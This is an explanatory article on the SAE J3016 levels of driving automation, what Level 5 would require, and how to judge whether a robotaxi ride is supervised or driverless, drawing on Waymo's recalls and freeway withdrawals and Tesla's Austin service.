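# SAE Level 5 driving autonomy and the difference between supervised and driverless robotaxis

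## What the SAE levels of driving automation describe

SAE J3016 is a technical standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 5 a machine does all of it, wherever and whenever an ordinary driver could. No company sells a Level 5 car or runs a Level 5 taxi service. The robotaxis (taxis driven by a computer) that carry passengers today are Level 4 at most, so they work only in places and conditions their makers have chosen.

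SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, publishes the J3016 standard. The current 41-page version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), consists mostly of definitions. It contains no safety requirements, and a car cannot pass or fail it. It sets out which parts of driving the human does, which the machine does, and who takes over when the machine can no longer handle the driving. This division of roles matters for robotaxis because a car supervised by an employee can drive down a street exactly as one with nobody watching over it would.

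### The driving task and its limits

The levels divide up the *dynamic driving task* (DDT), the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six parts of it:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable, with lights, horn and signals

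A driver who comes up behind a delivery van stopped in her lane can perform all six subtasks of the dynamic driving task (DDT) in ten seconds. She sees the van, works out that it is parked and not just waiting in traffic, slows down, decides to go round it, indicates, and steers out when a gap opens. Her earlier decision to visit her sister that afternoon was not part of the DDT, because the standard excludes the "strategic" side of driving: whether to travel, when, and where.

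Engineers use the term *object and event detection and response* (OEDR) for both watching the road and reacting to what happens there.

Most automated features do their share of this work only under certain conditions. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions that a feature's maker designed it for, such as road types, places, speeds, weather, time of day and sometimes clear lane markings. Drive Pilot, a feature that Mercedes-Benz sold in two US states, had a narrow ODD. Fortune (2024) reported that drivers could switch it on in heavy traffic jams, in daylight, on specific freeways in California and Nevada. All the conditions had to hold at once, so a traffic jam at midnight was outside the ODD. BMW's rival feature, Personal Pilot L3, was at the same level but had a different ODD, and BMW Group advertised that it worked in the dark.

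*Fallback* is the response when a feature fails or reaches the edge of its domain. If cruise control cuts out on the motorway, for example, the driver performs the fallback by putting her foot back on the accelerator and taking over the driving to continue the trip.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the aim is to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. A human driver with a burst tyre can reach it by stopping on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car in a city centre that has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the side of the road, parks and summons help. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, a stop in the car's own lane may also count, even though a stationary car in a live lane is a hazard to traffic behind it.

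### The six levels

With those terms the levels fit in a table. In it, "system" means the driving automation, and the domain is the ODD.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who performs the fallback | Domain | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | A car with automatic emergency braking and nothing more |
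| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited | Adaptive cruise control used alone |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | General Motors' Super Cruise |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A human who is ready to take over | Limited | Cars with conditional approval in China |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited | Waymo's driverless taxis |
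| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | None |

SAE International classes Level 1 and 2 systems as *driver support features* because a human driver does the rest of the driving and supervises. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software can perform the whole dynamic driving task (DDT), and SAE calls them an *automated driving system* (ADS).

The SAE levels count only automation that does part of the driving on a *sustained* basis. A car that has only automatic emergency braking is at Level 0, because the system brakes for a moment and then the driver carries on as before. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, since it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is Level 1. Adding lane centring, so that the system handles speed and steering together, makes it Level 2.

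Current examples of Level 3 are hard to find in late 2026 because BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both pulled back from it. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in its 7 Series in March 2024, for an extra €6,000. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, it let drivers turn to other activities at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW does not offer the feature in the facelifted 7 Series and attributes this to weak demand, though it is still developing the technology. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that in the United States the 2026 S-Class would get a driver-assistance system instead of an updated Drive Pilot, while its engineers work on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

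The limited operating domain seems to have been a bigger problem than the level itself, since drivers gain little from being allowed to look away from the road only for the length of a traffic jam. S&P Global (2026) described an expensive set of sensors and computers that for a long time worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways, and that regularly switched itself off.

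China, by contrast, granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and is working on a second batch, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Other makers are still testing. BYD has a permit to test several vehicles on the road at twice the speed of BMW's original feature, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Volkswagen began road tests in Hefei in October and wants its own technology ready by 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026).

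SAE International calls its levels nominal, meaning that the numbers label different ways of dividing the driving between human and system and do not rank them by merit, sophistication or order of arrival. Level 4 taxis can therefore be in service even though two of the best-known Level 3 products have gone off sale. Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades. Nothing crosses their path and the weather hardly matters, so it is fairly easy for the system to take full responsibility for the driving. A Level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and rain is much harder to build, despite its lower number.

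A level alone does not fully describe what a driving automation feature can do. "Level 4" covers both a car that parks itself in one garage and a car that crosses a large city at night. A full description also needs the feature's operational design domain (ODD), and J3016 calls the level and ODD together a *usage specification*. Only Levels 0 and 5 have no limited ODD to specify, and Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in lacking that limit.

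### Who watches the road, and who gets the car out of trouble

The human's job changes substantially at two of the boundaries between levels. The first is between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over watching the road.

A Level 2 feature can feel like a higher-level one from the driver's seat, because both steer the car and control its speed, possibly with nobody's hands on the wheel. But a Level 2 feature handles only some of the objects and events it will meet, so the driver has to watch all the time and handle the rest. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave the example of Super Cruise to Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's magazines. She said the person behind the wheel is still driving while it is engaged, because somebody may cut in or something may fall off the truck ahead, and the system does not guarantee a warning.

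Hands-free operation and speed are poor guides to a system's SAE level. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) reports that the company is launching a Hands-free Assist that works on motorways at up to 130 km/h and requires drivers to be ready to take over at any time. It is a Level 2 feature, whereas BMW's Personal Pilot, which worked only at 60 km/h or less, was Level 3 because the driver could stop watching the road.

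Carmakers have an interest in blurring this distinction. The label "Level 2++" appears in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026), a review of a system that follows a whole navigation route, including city junctions, but J3016 has no such level. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that there are "no in-betweens", and the reasoning is hard to fault, because a system that performs the whole driving task except when it makes a mistake still depends on a human to keep watch. The plus signs may well describe a more capable product, but the driver's responsibilities are the same.

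At Level 3, the standard calls the person in the driver's seat a *fallback-ready user*. She need not watch the road or the system, but she must stay *receptive*. SAE International compares this to the way people notice a fire alarm when it rings without having monitored it. The ADS must recognise when it is failing or about to leave its domain, alert the user with a *request to intervene*, and keep driving for at least several seconds while she takes the wheel. It must also handle any emergencies itself in the meantime. Wendling pointed out that handing over the driving makes no sense when every second counts, and German law already reflects that.

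If a tyre bursts and the car pulls to the left, the user is supposed to feel it and act, even if the system has not issued a request.

The second boundary is between Levels 3 and 4, where the system takes over the fallback too. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves in favourable circumstances, such as when there is an empty hard shoulder alongside. On a bridge with no shoulder, the same feature might have to call on the human. A feature that depends on the human some of the time stays at Level 3, and SAE International rules out describing it as a "partial" Level 4.

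A Level 4 system must work without relying on a human to take over. For example, a motorist might fall asleep while a Level 4 motorway feature is driving. As the end of the motorway approaches, the car alerts her that she should take over if she wants to get home. If she stays asleep, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. Nothing has gone wrong, because she was a passenger all along and the design never relied on her waking up.

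Put the same sleeper in a Level 3 car and the scene may end in a similar way, with the car stationary and its hazard lights on. Many people would conclude that the two systems are equivalent. Under J3016 they are not. The Level 3 design counted on a human response that never came, and the stop in lane was a *failure mitigation strategy*, a last resort that belongs to the vehicle and lies outside the fallback altogether. (Level 4 cars may have such a last resort as well, for rare catastrophes such as the loss of both main and backup power.)

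Therefore, only cars above the second boundary can operate without a human ready to take over. A taxi company that wants to send out cars with nobody in that role needs a system that can always handle a problem itself or at least move the car out of the way.

### One car, several levels

The SAE levels apply to the feature engaged at a given moment, although people speak of "a Level 2 car" or "a Level 4 car". One car may have features at several levels. SAE International describes a vehicle with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a highway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4.

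A person driving on local streets with all driving automation features switched off is driving at Level 0. The car is still at Level 0 if a child's ball rolls into the road and automatic emergency braking activates half a second before the driver brakes.

At Level 1, a driver might use adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car's distance from the lorry ahead while she steers. At Level 2, she might use a highway assistant on the motorway, which also steers. She has little to do with her hands or feet, but she is still the driver and must watch for hazards, such as a ladder falling off the lorry.

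Traffic then slows to a crawl, and the jam feature becomes available. She switches it on. At Level 3 she is no longer the driver and may answer her messages. Ten minutes later the jam clears. A fast, open motorway is outside the feature's domain, so the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving until she takes the wheel. She is then back at Level 0, or at Level 2 if she re-engages the assistant.

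The driver leaves the motorway, drives the car into town herself and gets out at the entrance to a car park. The car then finds a space on its own, now operating at Level 4 with nobody inside.

The car passed through five levels in under an hour with no change to its hardware. Whether she had to watch the road and whether she was expected to step in changed several times. If the car had hit something, an investigator would want to know which feature was engaged at that moment, rather than which was the most advanced one available. J3016 calls a car with a Level 3 feature on board a "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle" and a car being driven by that feature a "Level 3 ADS-operated vehicle".

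Referring to the level of a vehicle rather than of its feature does little harm when the vehicle is designed for an automated driving system (ADS) to drive it on every normal trip, because the two levels are then the same. Some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals.

### Where the levels came from

The SAE levels originated in Germany. In 2013 the Federal Highway Research Institute (Bundesanstalt für Strassenwesen, or BASt) published a report by T. M. Gasser and colleagues on the legal consequences of increasing vehicle automation, which included a set of levels. An SAE task force was already working on the same problem and, by SAE International's own account, largely adopted the German levels. It changed the names and supplied supporting definitions, including those of the dynamic driving task and the minimal risk condition. It also added full driving automation as the top level,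 which BASt had not described.

The first version of J3016 appeared in January 2014. The September 2016 revision by SAE International (2016) kept the original names, numbers and functional distinctions and clarified the lower levels. SAE revised it again in June 2018. It developed the April 2021 revision with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that the joint edition removed much of the North American jargon found in earlier versions. The joint edition also clarified the wording on Levels 3 and 4 and added definitions for people who assist a vehicle remotely.

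Use of the document is voluntary, but governments have built on its levels. The US Department of Transportation adopted the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, according to Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart*. China has gone further with GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which was public in final form by the start of September 2026, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

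The 2021 text is still current, but a replacement is in preparation. Work on it began in August 2023, according to the project entry *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* at DIN, the German standards institute. ISO moved the 2021 edition into the stage "to be revised" in June 2023 and completed that stage in October 2025. The British standards body lists the ISO edition as current and under review.

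## What Level 5 requires

SAE International defines Level 5, full driving automation, as the "sustained and unconditional" performance of the entire dynamic driving task (DDT) and the fallback by an automated driving system (ADS). The word "unconditional" is the only difference from the definition of Level 4.

FAME's *Level 5* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, repeats the 2021 wording and marks it as the current consensus.

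### The definition, part by part

*Sustained* means that the system responds to external events, such as another vehicle or a traffic sign, and keeps driving between them. A car that held its lane for 50 miles but needed a person at every junction would not qualify.

The driving task is the same at Level 5 as at the lower levels, so a passenger or a taxi company's dispatcher still chooses where the car goes.

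*Fallback* has fewer triggers at Level 5, because the car has no operational design domain (ODD) to leave. The remaining triggers are breakdowns, road conditions that a human driver couldn't handle either, and a passenger's request to stop. If a passenger asks to take the wheel, the system may delay the handover until it is safe.

*Unconditional* means that performance does not depend on an ODD. Under SAE International's definition, the car must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive a conventional car. Its design may not restrict driving by weather, time of day or location within that region.

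A Level 5 car would have to manage the driving that an ordinary person can, but nothing that would take a rally driver. This applies on public roads and in car parks and private campuses that are open to the public, but not on a farmer's private track. In one winter evening, an ordinary driver might drive through sleet on an unlit lane, reverse for an oncoming tractor, follow a steward's torch into a crowded car park and find on the way home that a fallen tree has closed the road.

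SAE International does not define "typically skilled", "reasonably" or "region of the world". Drivers in Lapland and Sicily expect different road conditions in January, so what Level 5 requires depends a good deal on how large the region is. The definition clearly excludes every robotaxi now in service, but it would be harder to apply to a car that came close to meeting it.

### What may stop a Level 5 car

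A Level 5 car is allowed to abandon a trip in conditions that would also force a human driver to give up. SAE International gives white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice as examples. In these conditions the car must perform the fallback, perhaps by pulling over and waiting for them to clear. To do that, it has to recognise the flood or ice in time, which can be as hard as driving through ordinary bad weather.

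A car can also still be Level 5 if it can drive on all roads in the United States but stays out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons. SAE International concedes that a literal requirement to drive anywhere a person can "might otherwise be impossible to achieve". The exception applies only if the limit is unrelated to what the technology can do.

By SAE International's reasoning, a taxi confined to one city falls short of Level 5, even if the company has a genuine business reason for the limit. The standard acknowledges that makers sometimes set an ODD with revenue or risk management in mind, but its example of such a limit is a whole country. SAE also rejects the phrase "full automation" for low-speed vehicles confined to a city centre, because people who cannot drive need a car that can make every trip a driver could make, and only Level 5 offers that.

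### What the level leaves open

J3016 sets no performance requirements, so a Level 5 car could in principle crash more often than a Level 4 car or a human driver. Judging how well a system drives requires crash records.

SAE International also allows a Level 5 vehicle to have remote assistants, who give advice while the car continues to drive itself. But if the design relied on a remote person to take over the driving after a failure, the feature would be Level 3.

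A Level 5 car may have a steering wheel and pedals. SAE International calls a car that either a person or the system can drive for a complete trip a *dual-mode vehicle*. In SAE's example, the owner of a Level 5 car sends it empty to the airport to collect several family members. The owner could also drive the same car to work.

### Three hard cases

A robotaxi that covers every street of a large city at any hour but stays in the depot when it snows is Level 4. To reach Level 5, it would have to operate both outside the city and in snow. A Level 5 car may decline to drive on glare ice, but it must be able to handle the snow-covered roads that people drive to work on all winter.

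Something close to this taxi exists, with a broad but still limited ODD. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a January filing with California's utilities regulator, describes the ODD that the state had approved for the company's driverless cars. It included freeways, city streets and rural roads, at all speed limits and all hours, in rain and fog. It did not allow driverless operation when snow or ice was widespread on the road, and the cars had to stay inside areas shown on two maps, one for each end of the state. Waymo could also tighten the limits for some or all of its cars at any time, for example around certain road features.

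Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, so a passenger cannot take over. SAE International warns against assuming that such a car must be Level 5. A vehicle built for an automated system to drive on every normal trip can still have an ODD that limits where its software can drive, as airport shuttles do.

The limits of a car's operating domain matter more to a private owner if the car has no steering wheel. The owner of a Level 4 car with a wheel can take over and keep driving when the domain ends, but a Level 4 Cybercab could not make a trip outside its domain at all. A car without controls would have to be Level 5, or very near it, to replace an ordinary family car, whereas a taxi company can decline trips its cars can't make.

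Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objects that people who buy a Cybercab might own a car for some months that neither they nor a computer could drive. Tesla said on 21 October that it was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, but it did not expect to give them software for unsupervised driving until the middle of 2027. The Cybercabs it was building in Texas at the time were all going to its own robotaxi fleet.

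The last case is a car that can drive everywhere except on one road. If its maker designed it to be Level 5 and only later found that it couldn't handle the road, SAE International does not automatically reclassify it as Level 4, because a flaw discovered in use differs from a limit built into the design. If the maker knew about the road and programmed the car to avoid it, the case for Level 5 would be weaker, because the definition allows no geographical restrictions by design. J3016 does not specify how many roads a car can fail on before it no longer qualifies as Level 5.

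### Problems that a Level 5 maker cannot leave out

The main difference between Level 4 and Level 5 is that the maker of a Level 4 system can exclude difficult roads or types of weather from its operating conditions. At Level 5, the engineers have to make the system handle them or show that a human driver could not have coped either.

A Level 5 car must handle unfamiliar roads, though it may use maps. One of SAE International's examples is a car that can drive on all "mapped roads" in the US that a person could navigate. The standard does not specify how detailed the maps may be, and even a perfect map goes out of date when a road crew puts out cones. Waymo told the regulator that its technology transfers well to new places, but that it validates the technology thoroughly in each one before starting driverless service. Its staff also study how people drive there and update the software. The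 maker of a Level 5 car would have to do this work for an entire country or build a system that didn't need it.

At roadworks, the car has to spot the cones and work out which lane is open when the barriers contradict the painted lines and the map. It also has to recognize that a police officer's raised hand can overrule a green light. The officer is part of the situation that the ADS must read and respond to, and SAE International does not treat an officer who directs a car in this way as a remote driver.

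A Level 5 system needs judgement as well as good sensors to drive in bad weather. It must keep going through heavy rain and ordinary snow, slow down as grip and visibility get worse, and stop at about the point where a sensible driver would. Stopping too late could kill somebody, but a system that stops too readily doesn't meet the Level 5 definition.

A Level 5 car also needs a safe way to stop wherever it is. Makers of Level 4 cars can favour roads with hard shoulders or low speeds. If a Level 5 car's computer fails in a tunnel or on a mountain pass, the car must still bring itself to a stable stop. SAE International describes systems that switch to a second computing module or a backup power supply, and a slower "limp-home mode" that a car can use while it looks for somewhere to stop. These features aren't unique to Level 5, but in a Level 5 car they have to work on every public road in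 the region.

### How a Level 4 domain shrinks

Some of these problems are hard even for Waymo, which has run a driverless service for years. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The Next Web (2026) reported that it drove into the water and nobody was hurt.

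J3016 would have allowed even a Level 5 car to stop for that flood. Waymo's car failed because it did not stop. Its sensors worked, but the system responded wrongly to the information they provided.

Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo first responded to the driving error by narrowing the conditions in which its cars could operate. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. It had not finished a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. Narrowing the domain was quick and sensible, but a company claiming Level 5 could not restrict its cars in this way.

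Waymo began to open freeway trips to the public in November 2025 but paused them in May 2026, after several cars drove on sections closed for construction. It then filed a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported the trips' return on 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

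The problem came back within months. On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and said the ban would last until Waymo showed it had corrected the deficiencies. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries, and its cars kept operating on ordinary streets.

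Waymo was ordered off California freeways on 11 November, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. Freeways had been open to its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

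By the end of the month Waymo had issued two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the first concerned closed freeway lanes, with eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo had no final fix, so the cars were to stay off freeways for the time being. The second concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, which Waymo had fixed in software before it filed the notice.

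Waymo had to improve its driving around police officers because it could not easily have removed officers from its domain, but it was able to remove freeways and did so.

A ban like California's would also test the legal exception at Level 5. Although the ban is a legal limit, the DMV imposed it because of how the cars drove, and SAE International's exception covers only limits that do not come from the technology. A company with a supposedly Level 5 car could not honestly keep the label by calling such a ban just a legal restriction.

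### A goal, or the edge of a growing domain?

People in the field have long disagreed about whether Level 5 is worth aiming at. In July 2020, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a conference in Shanghai that he expected the basic functions of Level 5 to be complete that year, but they were not. According to Dow, Tesla said every year for a decade that its customers' cars would drive unsupervised by the "end of next year", then in October 2026 changed its estimate to the middle of the following year.

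The new forecast could also come true without a Level 5 car. Tesla's system for customers was still Level 2 when the company made the forecast. As Dow notes, a car that drives with nobody paying attention could be Level 4 or Level 5, depending on the limits that come with the software. If Tesla released the software only for dry roads in Texas, for example, the car would fulfill the forecast at Level 4.

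Waymo has been expanding outwards from limited areas. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said in November 2018 that autonomy would always have some constraints. In January 2026 Waymo told the California regulator that it planned continued validation and "incremental expansion". On this view, a company would reach Level 5 by removing limits until none remained, and a taxi business has no particular need to go that far.

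In *Scientific American* in June 2016, Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted driverless vehicles in restricted settings fairly soon, but put cars that could drive in every situation as far off as 2075. The technology has moved so fast since then that the date deserves little weight, but driverless vehicles did come to restricted settings first, as he expected.

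The best argument for keeping Level 5 as a goal is that it would serve people who cannot drive, wherever they live. A robotaxi that works well in Los Angeles does not help a blind person in a small town, and companies that expand where fares are good may never reach that town. Car buyers have a similar interest, since they expect a car to work when they take it on holiday.

The argument on the other side is mostly practical. Each addition to the domain, such as heavy snow or remote roads, takes work and may bring in few passengers. It is also easier to gather evidence about a named city in known weather than to test a car for driving everywhere. The gradual approach therefore looks like the better engineering plan, and a Level 4 service can be very useful long before it can drive everywhere. But the freeway withdrawals are a reason to doubt that domains will keep growing until they cover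 everything, because they show that a company can add a type of road, run on it for months and then have to give it up.

### Whether anything is Level 5 now

No system on sale or in service carries a Level 5 designation in late 2026.

A vehicle can be officially called "fully autonomous" and still be limited to certain places and conditions. In August 2026 Nevada's transport regulator allowed Tesla, Waymo and a third company, Aviari, to carry paying passengers in "fully autonomous vehicles". Tesla may run up to 5,000 in its first year, and each of the others up to 1,000. But Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) says the companies may operate only in Clark County, the area around Las Vegas, and within an approved operational design domain. They also need separate permission from the county's aviation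 department to operate at its main airport.

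## What makes a robotaxi supervised or driverless

A robotaxi ride is supervised if any human is expected to notice the system's mistakes and act in time to prevent a crash, whether that person is at the wheel, in another car or in an office. A permit for "fully autonomous vehicles", like the ones Nevada granted, doesn't show whether an employee will be watching over the car.

### How to apply the test

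"Expected" refers to the job a company has given someone, regardless of how well they do it. SAE International likewise says that a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control "still has the role of driver". A ride is therefore still supervised even if the safety driver has dozed off.

The human must also be able to notice the mistake without an alert from the car. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one raises no alarm, because the software has not detected a problem. Only someone who is already watching the road can catch that kind of error, and the fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car is not required to watch.

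Supervising a robotaxi requires more than watching it. SAE International distinguishes *monitoring* a system's performance from *supervising* it, which includes responding when the system does something inappropriate. That response has to come before a crash. When the empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, nobody at the company had the job of braking.

SAE International's definition of *driverless operation* requires only that the car be empty or that nobody on board be a driver or a fallback-ready user. A Level 3 taxi could meet that definition while a person in an office stood ready to take over whenever the system requested it. Most passengers would be surprised to hear such a taxi called driverless. A stricter meaning is more useful for robotaxis, that no human, on board or remote, is driving or standing ready to take over.

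### Where the human can be

A *safety driver* sits at the wheel and can see, steer, brake and accelerate like an ordinary motorist, so she can prevent most crashes that give her a second or two of warning. If the system fails, she can keep driving. Software designed for Level 4 is supposed to perform the fallback itself, but a safety driver will often take over first. Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area have safety drivers because of California's rules, according to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

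A *safety monitor* in the front passenger seat sees almost as much as someone in the driver's seat, but she has no pedals and must lean across to reach the wheel. If she has just a stop button, she can prevent only the crashes that braking would prevent. She could stop a car that was rolling towards a pedestrian, but she couldn't steer it round a lorry that had pulled out too close for the car to stop in time. Stopping could itself be dangerous in a fast lane or on a level crossing.

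SAE International gives an example similar to a robotaxi's monitor. A person sits in the back seat while a Level 2 feature parks the car. She holds down a button on the key fob, ready to release it and stop the car if a dog runs into its path. SAE calls her a *remote driver*, even though she is inside the car, because she is watching the road and can stop the car but cannot reach the wheel or pedals. A robotaxi ride with a monitor is supervised either way, but whether the monitor is also a driver in this technical sense depends on what the maker designed the system to do.

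Some companies have sent a second car to follow the taxi. The taxi blocks part of the view of the people in that car, so they may well miss a child stepping out in front of it. If they have a radio link that can stop the taxi, they are supervising it, though from a poor position. Without the link they are only an escort, and can help move a stranded taxi but can't prevent a crash.

InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (2026) reports that a rider's video from January 2026 appears to show a chase car following a Tesla that had no safety monitor inside. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* acknowledged that the safety monitor might still be nearby. A video can't show whether anyone in the chase car could stop the taxi.

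A *distant observer* might watch one taxi's camera feeds for the whole trip, with the ability to stop the car or drive it remotely. That ride is supervised too, although the video arrives late and the connection can drop. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the result of an inquiry into seven companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels about four metres in that time, before the observer has begun to react.

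Most of the remote staff whom robotaxi companies talk about are *remote assistants*, who give information or advice when a car requests it. For instance, they may tell the car that the object in its lane is an empty bag it can drive over. Waymo told Senator Markey that it had about 70 such agents working at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, too few to watch every car continuously.

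Tesla's remote staff can also drive the cars, which Tesla described in its letter to Markey as a last resort. Attack of the Fanboy reported that an operator can take control only when the car is moving at about 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets an operator move a stuck car out of a junction, but it does not make the ride supervised, because the operator cannot take over when a car is about to run a red light at 30 mph.

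It is unclear whether Tesla's remote staff also watch moving cars and can order them to stop. Tesla does not disclose how many cars one person covers, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. One person per car would suggest supervision, while one for every 40 cars would practically rule it out.

Two other roles can look like supervision. A *dispatcher* checks that a car is ready, switches on its automated driving system and sends it into service. A *passenger* may be able to ask the car to pull over, but the company doesn't rely on her to spot the car's mistakes. An employee can also change roles during a trip. A Tesla remote worker is a remote assistant while she advises a stuck car and becomes a remote driver when she takes control of it.

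The table assumes a system designed to perform its own fallback.

| Arrangement | What the person can see | What the person can reach | What the person can prevent | Who performs the fallback | Supervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver at the wheel | The road, as any driver does | Wheel and pedals | Most crashes that give a second or two of warning | The safety driver if she takes over, otherwise the system | Yes |
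| Safety monitor in the passenger seat | Nearly the same view | A stop button, and the wheel at a stretch | Crashes that braking alone would prevent | The system, unless the monitor stops the car first | Yes |
| Following car with a stop command | The back of the taxi and part of the road ahead | The stop command | A few errors that develop slowly | The system, unless the follower stops the car first | Yes |
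| Following car with no link | The same | Nothing | Nothing | The system | No |
| Distant observer watching one car throughout | Camera pictures, slightly late | A stop command or remote controls | Some errors that develop slowly, while the connection holds | The observer if she has controls and takes over, otherwise the system | Yes |
| Remote assistant who answers requests | Camera pictures when the car asks for help | Advice to the car | Some errors in situations where the car has asked first | The system | No |
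| Empty front row and nobody assigned to watch | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | The system | No |

### Why an empty driver's seat is weak evidence

Three of the supervised arrangements in the table leave the driver's seat empty. A pedestrian who sees nobody at the wheel therefore can't tell whether the ride is driverless, because someone may be supervising it from the passenger seat, a car behind or the company's control room.

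People easily skip those checks. For example, S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* describes the cars as "driverless", although each had an employee on board to watch it.

The Next Web described a harder case from August 2026. A passenger in Austin filmed a Tesla with nobody at the wheel as it tried to get past a row of plastic posts around a widened kerb. The car approached hesitantly twice, reversing briefly in between, then ran into the posts and kept going. A remote operator may have approved the move. If so, a human contributed to the mistake, but the ride was not necessarily supervised, because approving a plan when the car requests it is different from watching for errors. The incident unfolded slowly enough that a person monitoring the ride with a stop button would probably have had time to prevent it.

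A robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals can still be supervised. It can't have a conventional safety driver, but an employee could sit inside with a stop button, and another could watch from an office. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) went too far in concluding that the Cybercab could not have human supervision because it lacks these controls.

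Conversely, a driverless taxi does not become supervised when a customer sits in the front left seat, because that customer is still a passenger.

### Tesla's service from June 2025

Tesla's robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, were supervised when the service opened on 22 June 2025, because a monitor sat in the front passenger seat. Invited customers could hail a Model Y through an app for a flat $4.20. Condon (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, put the fleet at 10 or 12 cars.

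In December, motorists saw Tesla robotaxis on the road with nobody inside, and the company confirmed that it was testing them. On 22 January 2026, Musk announced the first passenger rides in Austin with "no safety monitor in the car", though a monitor could still have been following in another car. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the company was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles" mixed into its wider fleet, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* (2026). Musk had earlier said that the whole fleet would have no safety drivers by the end of 2025.

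For months, therefore, some of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin carried a monitor while others operating the same afternoon did not. Statements that Tesla "had gone driverless" in January were true of only some cars.

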